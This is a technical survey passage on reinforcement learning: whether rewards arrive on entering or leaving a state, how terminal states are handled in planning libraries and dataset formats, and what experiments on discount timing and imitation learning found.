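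### Planning tools that accept state rewards

A planning program calculates the best policy from the transition probabilities and rewards it is given, without trial and error. A user can often enter the rewards as one number per state, and the program's formula then determines whether each reward is delivered on entering the state or on leaving it.

#### pymdptoolbox

In pymdptoolbox's *Markov Decision Process (MDP) Toolbox*, the Python source code calculates the value of each action as

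Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

If the user supplies one number per state, the program copies it to every action in that state, which gives departure reward. The program also accepts a number for every combination of action, state and next state, and averages these using the transition probabilities. INRAE's *MDP Toolbox for MATLAB* has a function that does the same. To get arrival reward in either program, the user can enter each state's number wherever that state is the next state.

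pymdptoolbox has no terminal states, so the user has to write an ended episode with an absorbing state. If D is absorbing and the corridor's numbers go in as state rewards, D pays 10 on every turn of its loop. At γ = 0.9, this gives D the value 100 and A the value 70.19. With a fifth state after D that carries 0 and absorbs the agent, the values of D and A become 10 and 4.58, as under departure reward with final payment.

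For tasks with a fixed number of periods, pymdptoolbox has a separate class, `FiniteHorizon`, with an optional terminal reward h that defaults to 0 for every state. With that default, an agent that starts in A in a three-period corridor with state rewards gets −2.71 whether it steps right or waits, because it leaves three cells marked −1 in either case. If the user sets h equal to the state rewards, stepping right is worth 4.58 and waiting −3.44. The code stores h as the value of the state after the final transition, so D's 10 has a weight of γ³, or 0.729. A comment in the code instead describes h as the reward for that transition, which would make the weight γ², or 0.81.

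#### POMDPs.jl

POMDPs.jl is a Julia package for decision problems. Its *API Documentation* lists reward functions that take the state and action, and optionally the next state. The task's author can therefore use r(s) or r(s′), but the package determines how terminal states are handled. The loop in the package's *Simulation Standard* first checks whether the current state is terminal. If not, it chooses an action, draws the next state, adds the reward multiplied by a weight that starts at 1, and then multiplies the weight by γ. The loop stops at a terminal state, so it never adds a reward for leaving one, and the state's value is 0 by definition.

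POMDPs.jl's *GridWorld MDP Tutorial* uses an extra state to avoid this problem. Its 10×10 grid has the same four rewards as Poole and Mackworth's, but the +10 and +3 squares end the episode. The tutorial calls these squares terminal, although they are ordinary states in the code. The agent receives the square's reward when it acts there, and the action moves it to a terminal state at (−1, −1), outside the grid. This has the same effect as Berkeley's exit action. If a user declared the +10 square itself terminal, the agent would never receive the 10.

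The tutorial's printed output confirms that the reward comes on leaving a square. The program starts with values of 0 and prints the largest change in each round of updates. The first change is 10, when the +10 square gets its own reward. The second is 6.3 (0.9 × 0.7 × 10), the discounted value of a neighbouring square from which the agent reaches the +10 square with probability 0.7. If the reward came on arrival, the neighbouring square would have the value 7 after the first round.

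A task can define both r(s, a) and r(s, a, s′), since some solvers accept only r(s, a). POMDPs.jl's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* includes code that calculates r(s, a) by averaging r(s, a, s′) over the next states. If an author instead sets r(s, a) to r(s) and r(s, a, s′) to r(s′), the two functions define different tasks. A solver that uses r(s, a) then plans with departure reward, while the simulator scores the plan with arrival reward. In the earlier example with a pit one move away, the solver would choose the pit and calculate a reward of −0.04 for that move, but the simulator would give −1.

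#### PRISM

PRISM is a program that analyses systems that involve chance, for example to find how long a network protocol takes on average. A model can have rewards on states and on transitions, and the query `R=? [ F "goal" ]` computes the expected total reward up to when the system reaches a goal state. *Reward-based properties*, in the current manual (version 4.10.1), specifies that this total leaves out the goal state's own reward. State rewards therefore follow plain departure reward in this query, but the total includes any reward on the transition into the goal.

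This rule suits the query's usual purpose of measuring time. If every state has a reward of 1, the result is the number of steps to the goal, and including the goal's own reward would make the count one too high. In continuous-time models, PRISM treats a state reward as a rate per unit of time, like Howard's yield. The system has spent no time in the goal on arrival, so the goal's reward adds nothing.

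Since PRISM requires non-negative rewards for this kind of query, the corridor needs costs of 1 on A, B and C. Suppose D carries a closing cost of 10. For an agent that always steps right, PRISM's definitions give these totals:

| Query and position of the 10 | No discount | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Until the goal, 10 on D | 3 | 2.71 |
| Until the goal, 10 on the move into D | 13 | 10.81 |
| First three steps, 10 on D | 3 | 2.71 |
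| First four steps, 10 on D | 13 | 10 |

The last row adds D's cost as a terminal cost, weighted by γ³. This works only because the agent reaches D after exactly three moves. If D loops back to itself, a five-step query would count D's cost of 10 twice.

PRISM also handles runs that miss the goal differently from the earlier sections. It returns infinity for an undiscounted goal query if the probability of reaching the goal is below 1. A query for the agent's maximum reward is therefore useless in the corridor if the agent is allowed to wait forever, even when the goal's reward is on a transition.

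### How logs line up rewards and states

Many programs learn from stored runs instead of a live environment. Most formats store each step as a row with an observation, an action and a reward, but they can differ in which reward the row holds. *RLDS* (Ramos, Girgin and colleagues, 2021) calls the two layouts SAR (state, action, reward) and RSA (reward, state, action). A SAR row holds the reward that follows its action. An RSA row holds the reward from the previous action, which came with the row's observation, so the first row has no reward.

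RLDS, a set of tools for recording and sharing reinforcement learning data, stores rows in SAR order (state, action, reward) and can convert them to other layouts. DeepMind's *dm_env*, an interface like Gymnasium's, returns a `TimeStep` containing everything the environment produces on a transition, including the reward and the new observation. TF-Agents groups the same fields. A program that writes each `TimeStep` to a row, followed by the next action, produces an RSA log (reward, state, action). RLDS's own recorder works with dm_env environments, so it has to move each reward to the previous row when it saves the data.

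TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library for PyTorch, stores the current observation and the action at the top level of a record, and the new observation and the reward in a part labelled "next". Each record is a complete transition, so it is easy to see which move the reward belongs to. Minari's format, described in the Farama Foundation's *Dataset Standards*, keeps observations and rewards in separate lists. The reward at index t belongs to the move from observation t to observation t + 1, so a complete run has one more observation than it has rewards.

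Here is the corridor run from A to D, with arrival rewards, in both of the layouts that Ramos and colleagues describe:

| Row | SAR | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, right, −1 | none, A, right |
| 2 | B, right, −1 | −1, B, right |
| 3 | C, right, 10 | −1, C, right |
| 4 | D, none, none | 10, D, none |

Both logs describe the same run, and the choice between them is as harmless as the choice between R_t and R_{t+1}. The trouble starts when a program written for one layout reads the other. If it replaces missing rewards with 0, it assigns these rewards to the moves:

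| Reading | A to B | B to C | C to D | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1 | −1 | 10 | 6.2 |
| RSA log read as SAR | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.71 |
| SAR log read as RSA | −1 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

When a program reads an RSA log as SAR, every reward comes one step late. The reward for entering a state is read as the reward for leaving it, except in the first row, which has no reward. The goal's 10 is lost because the SAR format has no reward in the last row. In an endless task with rewards on states, this shift wouldn't change the best policy. It could if rewards depended on actions, because each action's reward would then be credited to the next action.

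The opposite misreading moves each reward one step earlier, so the agent seems to earn the goal's 10 by entering C. This can do more harm than the return of 8 suggests. Suppose that in another run the agent waits once in C before stepping right into D. In the misread log, waiting earns 10 and the step into D earns 0. Waiting also leaves the agent in C, where it can apparently earn 10 again. If a Q-learner replays this run many times, its estimate for waiting climbs towards 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and it learns never to enter the goal.

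A constant reward can make it hard to notice that a log has been misread. In a misread CartPole log with the default reward, nearly every move still earns 1. With `sutton_barto_reward`, reading RSA as SAR removes the only −1, so every run has a return of 0. The position of the empty reward shows the log's format more reliably than the return does. It is in the first row of an RSA log and the last row of a SAR log, although some programs write a 0 instead of leaving it empty, which looks like an ordinary reward.

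RLDS also marks the last row of a run separately from a terminal state, so a reader can tell a time limit from a real ending. The last row keeps the final observation. If the reward is a known function of the state, a user can calculate r(s_T) from that observation and add it to a log of departure rewards. Ramos and colleagues point out that many public datasets contain only pairs of states and actions without their order in time. A user of such a dataset can't tell where a run ended.

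### A two-state test

A very small task is enough to find out what a library does. It has two states, X and Y, and a single action, which leads from X to Y. X carries 0, Y carries 1, the episode ends at Y, and γ is 0.5. The values of the two states reveal the rule:

| Value of X | Value of Y | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Departure reward, with Y's 1 lost |
| 0.5 | 1 | Departure reward with final payment |
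| 1 | 0 | Arrival reward |
| 1 | 2 | Departure reward, with Y paying forever |
| 1.5 | 1 | Arrival reward, with Y's 1 counted again as a terminal value |
| 2 | 2 | Arrival reward, with Y paying forever |

At γ = 0.5, the value of X can't distinguish a single reward on arrival from an endless series of rewards that starts one step later, because the series adds up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, the same as the single reward. If a program reports only the value of X, repeating the test with γ = 0.4 separates the two cases, because the arrival reward still gives 1 while the endless series gives 0.67.

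The code and definitions above lead to these results for X at γ = 0.5:

| Library | How the user enters the task | Value of X |
|---|---|---|
| pymdptoolbox | State rewards, Y absorbing | 1 |
| pymdptoolbox | State rewards, one period, default h | 0 |
| pymdptoolbox | State rewards, one period, h = 1 for Y | 0.5 |
| POMDPs.jl | r(s), Y terminal | 0 |
| POMDPs.jl | r(s′), Y terminal | 1 |
| POMDPs.jl | r(s), extra terminal state after Y | 0.5 |
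| PRISM | State reward on Y, discounted goal query | 0 |
| PRISM | Reward on the move into Y, discounted goal query | 1 |

Gymnasium doesn't calculate values, but one call to `step()` from X returns 1 if the environment uses arrival reward and 0 if it uses departure reward. To test a learning program, the user can train it on a version that returns 1 and check that its estimate for X approaches 1. An estimate of 0 may mean that the program treats the reward as a departure reward or that the log is misaligned, since either error discards the only reward in this task. Printing the stored transition from X to Y shows whether the 1 was already missing there or the program lost it when reading the log.

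## Experiments on discount timing and terminal rewards

Most of the calculations so far assume steps of equal length and rewards written by a designer. Experimenters have studied two cases where this isn't so: robot control, where the time between decisions varies, and imitation learning, where a program infers the reward from demonstrations and nobody has decided what the end of an episode is worth.

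### Discounting at one end of a step, rewards at the other

A robot moves in continuous time, even if its controller acts only every few hundredths of a second. Its return is properly the integral over time of the reward at each moment multiplied by that moment's discount. A learning program has to approximate this integral with a sum over steps. The standard Riemann sum takes the discounted reward at one point in each step and multiplies it by the step's length. A left-point sum uses the start of each step, and a right-point sum uses the end.

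De Asis and Sutton point out that the usual return in reinforcement learning combines the reward from the end of each step with the discount from its start. The reward arrives with the next observation, and many robot environments calculate it from the next state, yet the first reward has weight γ⁰ = 1. The sum still approaches the correct integral as the steps get shorter, but for steps of noticeable length it is less accurate than a pure right-point sum.

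Suppose γ is 0.8 per second and a robot earns a steady reward of 1 per second over a one-second step. The exact discounted reward is 0.896. The usual return gives 1, an error of 0.104, and a right-point sum gives 0.8, an error of 0.096. The right-point error is smaller because the discount falls fastest at the start of the step, so its average over the step is closer to its final value than to its initial one.

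Starting the discount one step earlier fixes the problem. This multiplies each reward by an extra factor of γ^Δ, where Δ is the length in seconds of the step that produced the reward. When all steps have the same length, the change only rescales the rewards by a constant.

### Steps of unequal length

An agent chooses once between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 after 1 second, and the other gives a reward of 1.2 after 3 seconds. Either reward ends the episode.

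| Return | 1 after 1 second | 1.2 after 3 seconds | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1 | 1.2 | Second |
| Corrected | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8³ × 1.2 = 0.614 | First |

The usual return takes no account of the wait, because each payment is the first reward of its run and has weight 1. (De Asis and Sutton treat rewards as rates and multiply them by the length of the step. The payments here are totals, equal to rates of 1 and 0.4 per second.)

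The corrected values are exact if each payment comes at the end of its step. If the reward builds up evenly during the step, the exact values are 0.896 and 0.875, so the first action is still slightly better. The slower action becomes better once its total reward exceeds about 1.23. The usual return switches to the slower action too early, at 1, and the corrected return switches too late, at 1.56. For totals between 1.23 and 1.56, only the usual return ranks the two actions correctly, so a smaller error in each value doesn't guarantee a better choice between actions. De Asis and Sutton acknowledge that the discount should match the time of the reward if the designer knows it. They also suggest integrating the discount exactly over each step, which would give the right values for a reward that builds up evenly.

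A program that can observe rewards within a step doesn't need the correction. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) describes two ways to discount when a lift controller's decisions are unevenly spaced. The program can discount every short "infra-step" between decisions, or add up the rewards and apply one discount per decision, however long the decision lasts. With infra-steps of one second, the first method values the two payments above at 1 and 0.8² × 1.2 = 0.768. These are the corrected values divided by 0.8, so the first action is still better. The second method values them at 1 and 1.2, which makes the second action better. According to the paper, little theory exists to guide the choice between the two methods.

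*About Time* (2025) also leaves the first reward undiscounted. Its agent chooses how long to wait before each move, and the penalty for waiting is 1 per unit of time. In one example with γ = 0.9, the agent waits 0.1 units of time, earns 5 for its first move, and then earns 7 for its second. The paper discounts the waiting penalty continuously and gives the 7 a weight of 0.9^1.1, but the 5 keeps its full weight however long the agent waits. The total is 11.13. Discounting the 5 for the wait would lower the total to 11.08.

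Arrival reward and departure reward also differ when steps are unequal, because the discount varies between transitions, as in White's scheme. If rewards are lump sums attached to states, De Asis and Sutton's correction turns arrival reward into departure reward with final payment, apart from the starting state's reward. In the example above, the two timings would therefore disagree about which action is best, even though both count the final payment. De Asis and Sutton's experiments don't test this change in timing, because they multiply each reward by the length of the step before it. A reward that an agent collects in a state until it leaves would depend on the length of the step out of that state.

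### Integrating random signals

De Asis and Sutton first tested the two sums without learning. They generated random three-second reward signals. Some were sums of six sine waves, which resemble the rewards of a walking robot, and others were sums of six bell curves, which resemble rewards for being near a target. They divided each signal into 5 to 100 steps, used discounts of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 per second, and compared both sums with a very fine approximation of the integral.

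The usual return had a larger error than the right-point sum in every setting, averaged over a million signals of each type. The gap narrowed as γ approached 1, where the two sums are equal. At γ = 0.5, the usual return is about 1.5 times the right-point sum with five steps of 0.6 seconds each, but only 2% larger with 100 steps.

De Asis and Sutton note that when steps are equal, a smaller error makes the return a better prediction of the integral but doesn't help an agent choose actions. They therefore repeated the test with steps of random length at γ = 0.75. Errors generally rose, and the usual return was again worse in every setting. In a third test, they replaced the exponential discount with a second random signal, and the gap widened sharply. This suggests that mixing values from the two ends of a step is a poor way to integrate products in general, though few agents have a discount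 that varies randomly.

### The Servo Reacher study

The control experiment, which De Asis and Sutton presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2024, used a simulated motor. The agent sets the motor's voltage to turn a shaft to a target angle. An episode ends when the shaft is within 0.1 radians of the target and nearly still, or after four seconds. The reward depends on the distance to the target after the step, so it is an arrival reward. (The paper's appendix prints the distance without a minus sign, which would reward the agent for staying away from the target. This is presumably a misprint.)

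The target time between decisions was 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. One step in a hundred instead lasted about a second, to imitate a communication failure. The discount was 0.25 per second, or about 0.95 per 40-millisecond step.

The agents learned with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. Both versions multiplied each reward by the length of its step and discounted the influence of past actions according to the time that had passed. The only difference was that the corrected version also multiplied each reward by γ^Δ, so the comparison isolates the timing of the discount. De Asis and Sutton scored both versions by the integral return, averaged over 100 runs of 25 simulated minutes each.

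De Asis and Sutton tested both versions at a range of step sizes, because a comparison at a single step size (which sets how far each update moves the policy) would have been misleading. The correction makes the rewards smaller, which shrinks the updates as a smaller step size would. The corrected version therefore lagged behind at small step sizes. After allowing for this difference in update size, they found that the corrected version never did worse and could do significantly better, with a larger advantage at longer target intervals.

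That last result is hard to explain. De Asis and Sutton expect larger gains with longer intervals because the average of γ^Δ is further below 1. But only variation between step lengths can produce a lasting difference between the two versions. If all steps had the same length, however long, changing the algorithm's step size would make the versions identical. A step that is 10 milliseconds longer than its target gets an extra factor of about 0.986, whether the target is 40 or 120 milliseconds, so the random noise changes the relative weights of rewards by the same amount in all three conditions.

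The one-second delays have a much larger effect. The usual return multiplies each reward by the length of its step, so a reward after a one-second delay weighs 25 times as much as one after a 40-millisecond step. The correction reduces this to about 6.6 times. It could help just by limiting rare, very large updates. De Asis and Sutton report that in smaller experiments, which they don't present, the delays did not strongly affect their conclusions.

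The study covers one algorithm and one simulated task, with a steep discount. At a discount of 0.99 per 40-millisecond step, an extra 10 milliseconds would change a reward's weight by only 0.25%, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

### When an ended episode counts as zero

In imitation learning, an agent learns to behave like an expert from examples of the expert's behavior. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a state and action came from the expert. The agent's reward is a function that increases with D, so the agent gets more reward when the discriminator rates its behavior as more likely to be the expert's.

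Several reward functions are in use, and they differ in sign:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.105 | 0.693 | 2.303 |
| log D | −2.303 | −0.693 | −0.105 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed why the sign of the reward matters. Existing programs gave the agent no reward after an episode ended. If every reward is positive, the agent therefore loses reward when an episode ends and has a reason to prolong it, whatever the expert did. Ending the episode avoids further negative rewards if every reward is negative. The third function, from a method called AIRL, can have either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to finish early.

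Their example has two ordinary states, s₁ and s₂, and a goal. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal. The agent makes one detour, going from s₂ back to s₁ before it finishes. An ideal discriminator that compares these two runs gives D = 0.5 for the move from s₁ to s₂, D = 2/3 for the move to the goal and D = 0 for the detour. With the reward −log(1 − D) and γ = 0.99, the returns are

- expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78
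- detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.693 + 0.970 × 1.099 = 2.44.

The agent earns more than the expert by taking the detour, even though the discriminator correctly gives no reward for the step back. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for moving from s₁ to s₂ were less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal.

#### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator judge the ending too. They add an absorbing state after each terminal transition, in the expert's runs as well as the agent's, and mark it with an extra number in the state description. The discriminator then learns a reward r_abs for being there. If r_last is the reward for the final action, the return from that action onwards is

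r_last + γr_abs + γ²r_abs + ... = r_last + γr_abs/(1 − γ).

In the example, if each run adds one absorbing transition to the discriminator's data, r_abs is 0.981. This reward contributes 98.1 from the moment the agent arrives, so a delay of two steps noticeably lowers the return. The expert's route now returns 97.7 and the detour 96.4.

This correction adds an endless series of rewards, not just the final one that is left out when an episode ends and reward is given on leaving a state. At γ = 0.99, even a small r_abs can outweigh all the reward the agent received during the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues found that calculating the absorbing state's value with the closed formula made training "much less stable", so they had the program learn it step by step.

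#### Results with and without the correction

Kostrikov and colleagues tested an agent with a constant reward instead of a learned one. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information from the expert. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to keep hopping without falling, this agent still scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's score and higher than that of behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. A good score in Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything from the demonstrations.

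The opposite problem appeared in two tasks for a simulated robot arm, which had to reach a block or push one block next to another as quickly as possible. People had supplied the demonstrations using a virtual reality headset. With the positive reward and no treatment of absorbing states, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, while the full new method learned quickly. According to its pseudocode, the new method uses log D − log(1 − D), so the two agents may have differed in their reward function as well as their treatment of absorbing states. A separate test with AIRL's discriminator better isolates the effect of the learned absorbing-state reward, because it switched only that reward on or off and kept the learning algorithm the same.

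### A pair of tests with opposite rewards

A program biased towards long episodes appears to work well in any task where long episodes are desirable. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks designed to expose this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or end the episode early by going from the second state to a terminal state. Every state has a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should continue, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should stop as soon as it can.

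Freire and colleagues trained three implementations of GAIL on demonstrations from an optimal expert, using 15 random seeds for each. The returns below are for an agent that starts in the first state.

| Task | Stop after two moves | Continue for ten | GAIL in *imitation* and Stable Baselines | GAIL in Fu's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyTerm+ | 2 | 10 | Matches the expert | Worse than random |
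| EarlyTerm− | −2 | −10 | Worse than random | Matches the expert |

Implementations of the same published method therefore have opposite biases. A researcher who tested them on only one of the two tasks would have concluded that some worked perfectly and others were broken.

Freire and colleagues also tested a program that learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of short clips. Its performance ranged from random to expert level. All the clips had the same length and therefore the same total reward, so the comparisons contained no information. The program kept its initial reward function, which sometimes happened to suit the task.

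The pair of tests can't distinguish arrival reward from departure reward. An agent that stops after two moves leaves two states and enters two states, all with the same reward, so the total is 2 or −2 whether reward comes on entering or leaving. With either timing, the tests detect a false assumption about what follows the ending.

### A closed formula that works

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, returned to the closed formula that had been unstable for Kostrikov and colleagues. Their method builds on IQ-Learn, which learns action values directly and works out the implied rewards from them. They showed that a common version of IQ-Learn is equivalent to reinforcement learning with two fixed rewards, r_max for the expert's transitions and r_min for the agent's. The value of an absorbing state s_A is then

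V(s_A) = r_A/(1 − γ),

where r_A is r_max if the expert entered the state and r_min if the agent did.

The test used rewards of 2 and −2, with γ = 0.99. When the agent ends an episode, the target for its last action is −2 + 0.99 × (−200) = −200. IQ-Learn assumes zero value after the episode ends, so its target would be only −2, a mild penalty compared with what an agent can accumulate by continuing to earn −2 a step.

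The formula probably works here because the rewards are fixed. At γ = 0.99 it multiplies the absorbing state's reward by 99 in the target for the last action, so an error of 0.1 in a learned reward would become an error of 9.9. Al-Hafez and colleagues know both rewards in advance, and they also clip the estimated values to the range from −200 to 200.

The first test of the correction was a small navigation task in which the agent had to reach a green area and the episode ended if it entered a red one. The expert never went near the red area. IQ-Learn's rule penalised entering it too little, so the agent often failed to reach the green area, whereas the corrected agent reached it reliably.

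The second test used Humanoid, a simulated walking figure. Al-Hafez and colleagues chose it because episodes rarely end early in two of the other standard tasks, and two more are too easy to show the effect. With clipping and the absorbing-state formula, the agent learned to walk, and its estimates for actions that ended the episode settled at −200. With clipping alone, those estimates stayed between −2 and −6, and some runs failed. In the failed runs, the estimates for ordinary actions were close to these values or lower, so falling over looked no worse than walking. With neither clipping nor the formula, the estimates exploded in some runs. The failures with clipping alone can't be due to a different algorithm or reward function, because the first two conditions differ only in how the program treats absorbing states.

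### Shifting a known reward

The same bias appears when a designer supplies the reward. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi trained agents to balance a double pendulum on a cart, where an episode ends if the pendulum falls. One version used the original rewards, which are positive. The other subtracted 10, the highest possible reward, from every step. Both versions gave the state after a fall the value 0. These are the average scores over 12 random seeds, measured with the original rewards:

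| Algorithm | Simulator | Positive rewards | Negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on PPO | MuJoCo | 5,501 | 36 |
| Based on PPO | PyBullet | 8,341 | 141 |
| Based on SAC | MuJoCo | 8,662 | 36 |
| Based on SAC | PyBullet | 7,458 | 140 |

When Kobayashi lowered the value after a fall, the scores with negative rewards rose to between 6,020 and 9,125.

Kobayashi reasons that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so describes the low scores as a failure to learn that policy. But the best policy can change when the agent can end the episode, as in the earlier examples with shifted rewards. Suppose balancing earns −0.5 per step after the shift. At γ = 0.99, never falling gives a return of −50, and falling after four steps gives about −2. The agents that fell quickly were maximising the return they had been given. The lower terminal value restored the behaviour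 Kobayashi wanted by changing the task, much as Al-Hafez and colleagues did with their −200.

A small test on a real robot with five motorised joints had a similar result. The robot had to swing from a bar, all its rewards were negative, and an episode ended if a motor drew too much current. With a terminal value of 0, the agent learned to overload a motor as fast as it could.

### Recent work and the missing comparison

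*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports the same effect in a new setting, where a human expert can stop a robot that is about to make a mistake. Treating these stops as terminations made the robot put avoiding them above everything else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when the reward added for fine-tuning was zero at every step, so the termination alone had changed the policy. The paper instead treats a stop as a truncation.

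Other remedies depend on knowing whether an episode ends in success or failure. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes a method that shifts a learned reward until it is always negative, which encourages a robot to finish its task. This suits tasks that end in success. In Hopper, where episodes end with a fall, the same shift would encourage the robot to fall.

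*Arrive and Survive* (2026) finds a related bias in contrastive methods for reaching goals, which learn from pairs of states in the same run. After a failure there are no more states to compare. If a run fails after two steps and γ is 0.9, the states after the present one should have a total weight of 0.19. A method that treats them as the whole future gives them a total weight of 1, so it overestimates the chance of reaching any goal among them. The paper corrects both the estimates and the policy for the missing weight, and reports that agents survive longer and reach more goals.

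The reward on the last step can also differ between tasks in the same study, as it does for three simulated robots in *SafeExplorer* (2026). Ant receives its bonus of 1 for being healthy even on the step that ends the episode, as CartPole does by default. Go1 loses the bonus on that step, and HalfCheetah receives a penalty of −1. A difference in results between these robots could therefore come partly from their final rewards.

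None of these later papers repeats the Servo Reacher study, and no experiment described here trains the same agent on the same state rewards, once with arrival reward and once with departure reward. Such a test would have to deliver the terminal state's reward under both timings, or it would measure the effect of a missing reward. It would also need a step size tuned separately for each timing, because departure reward shrinks the differences between policies by a factor of γ.
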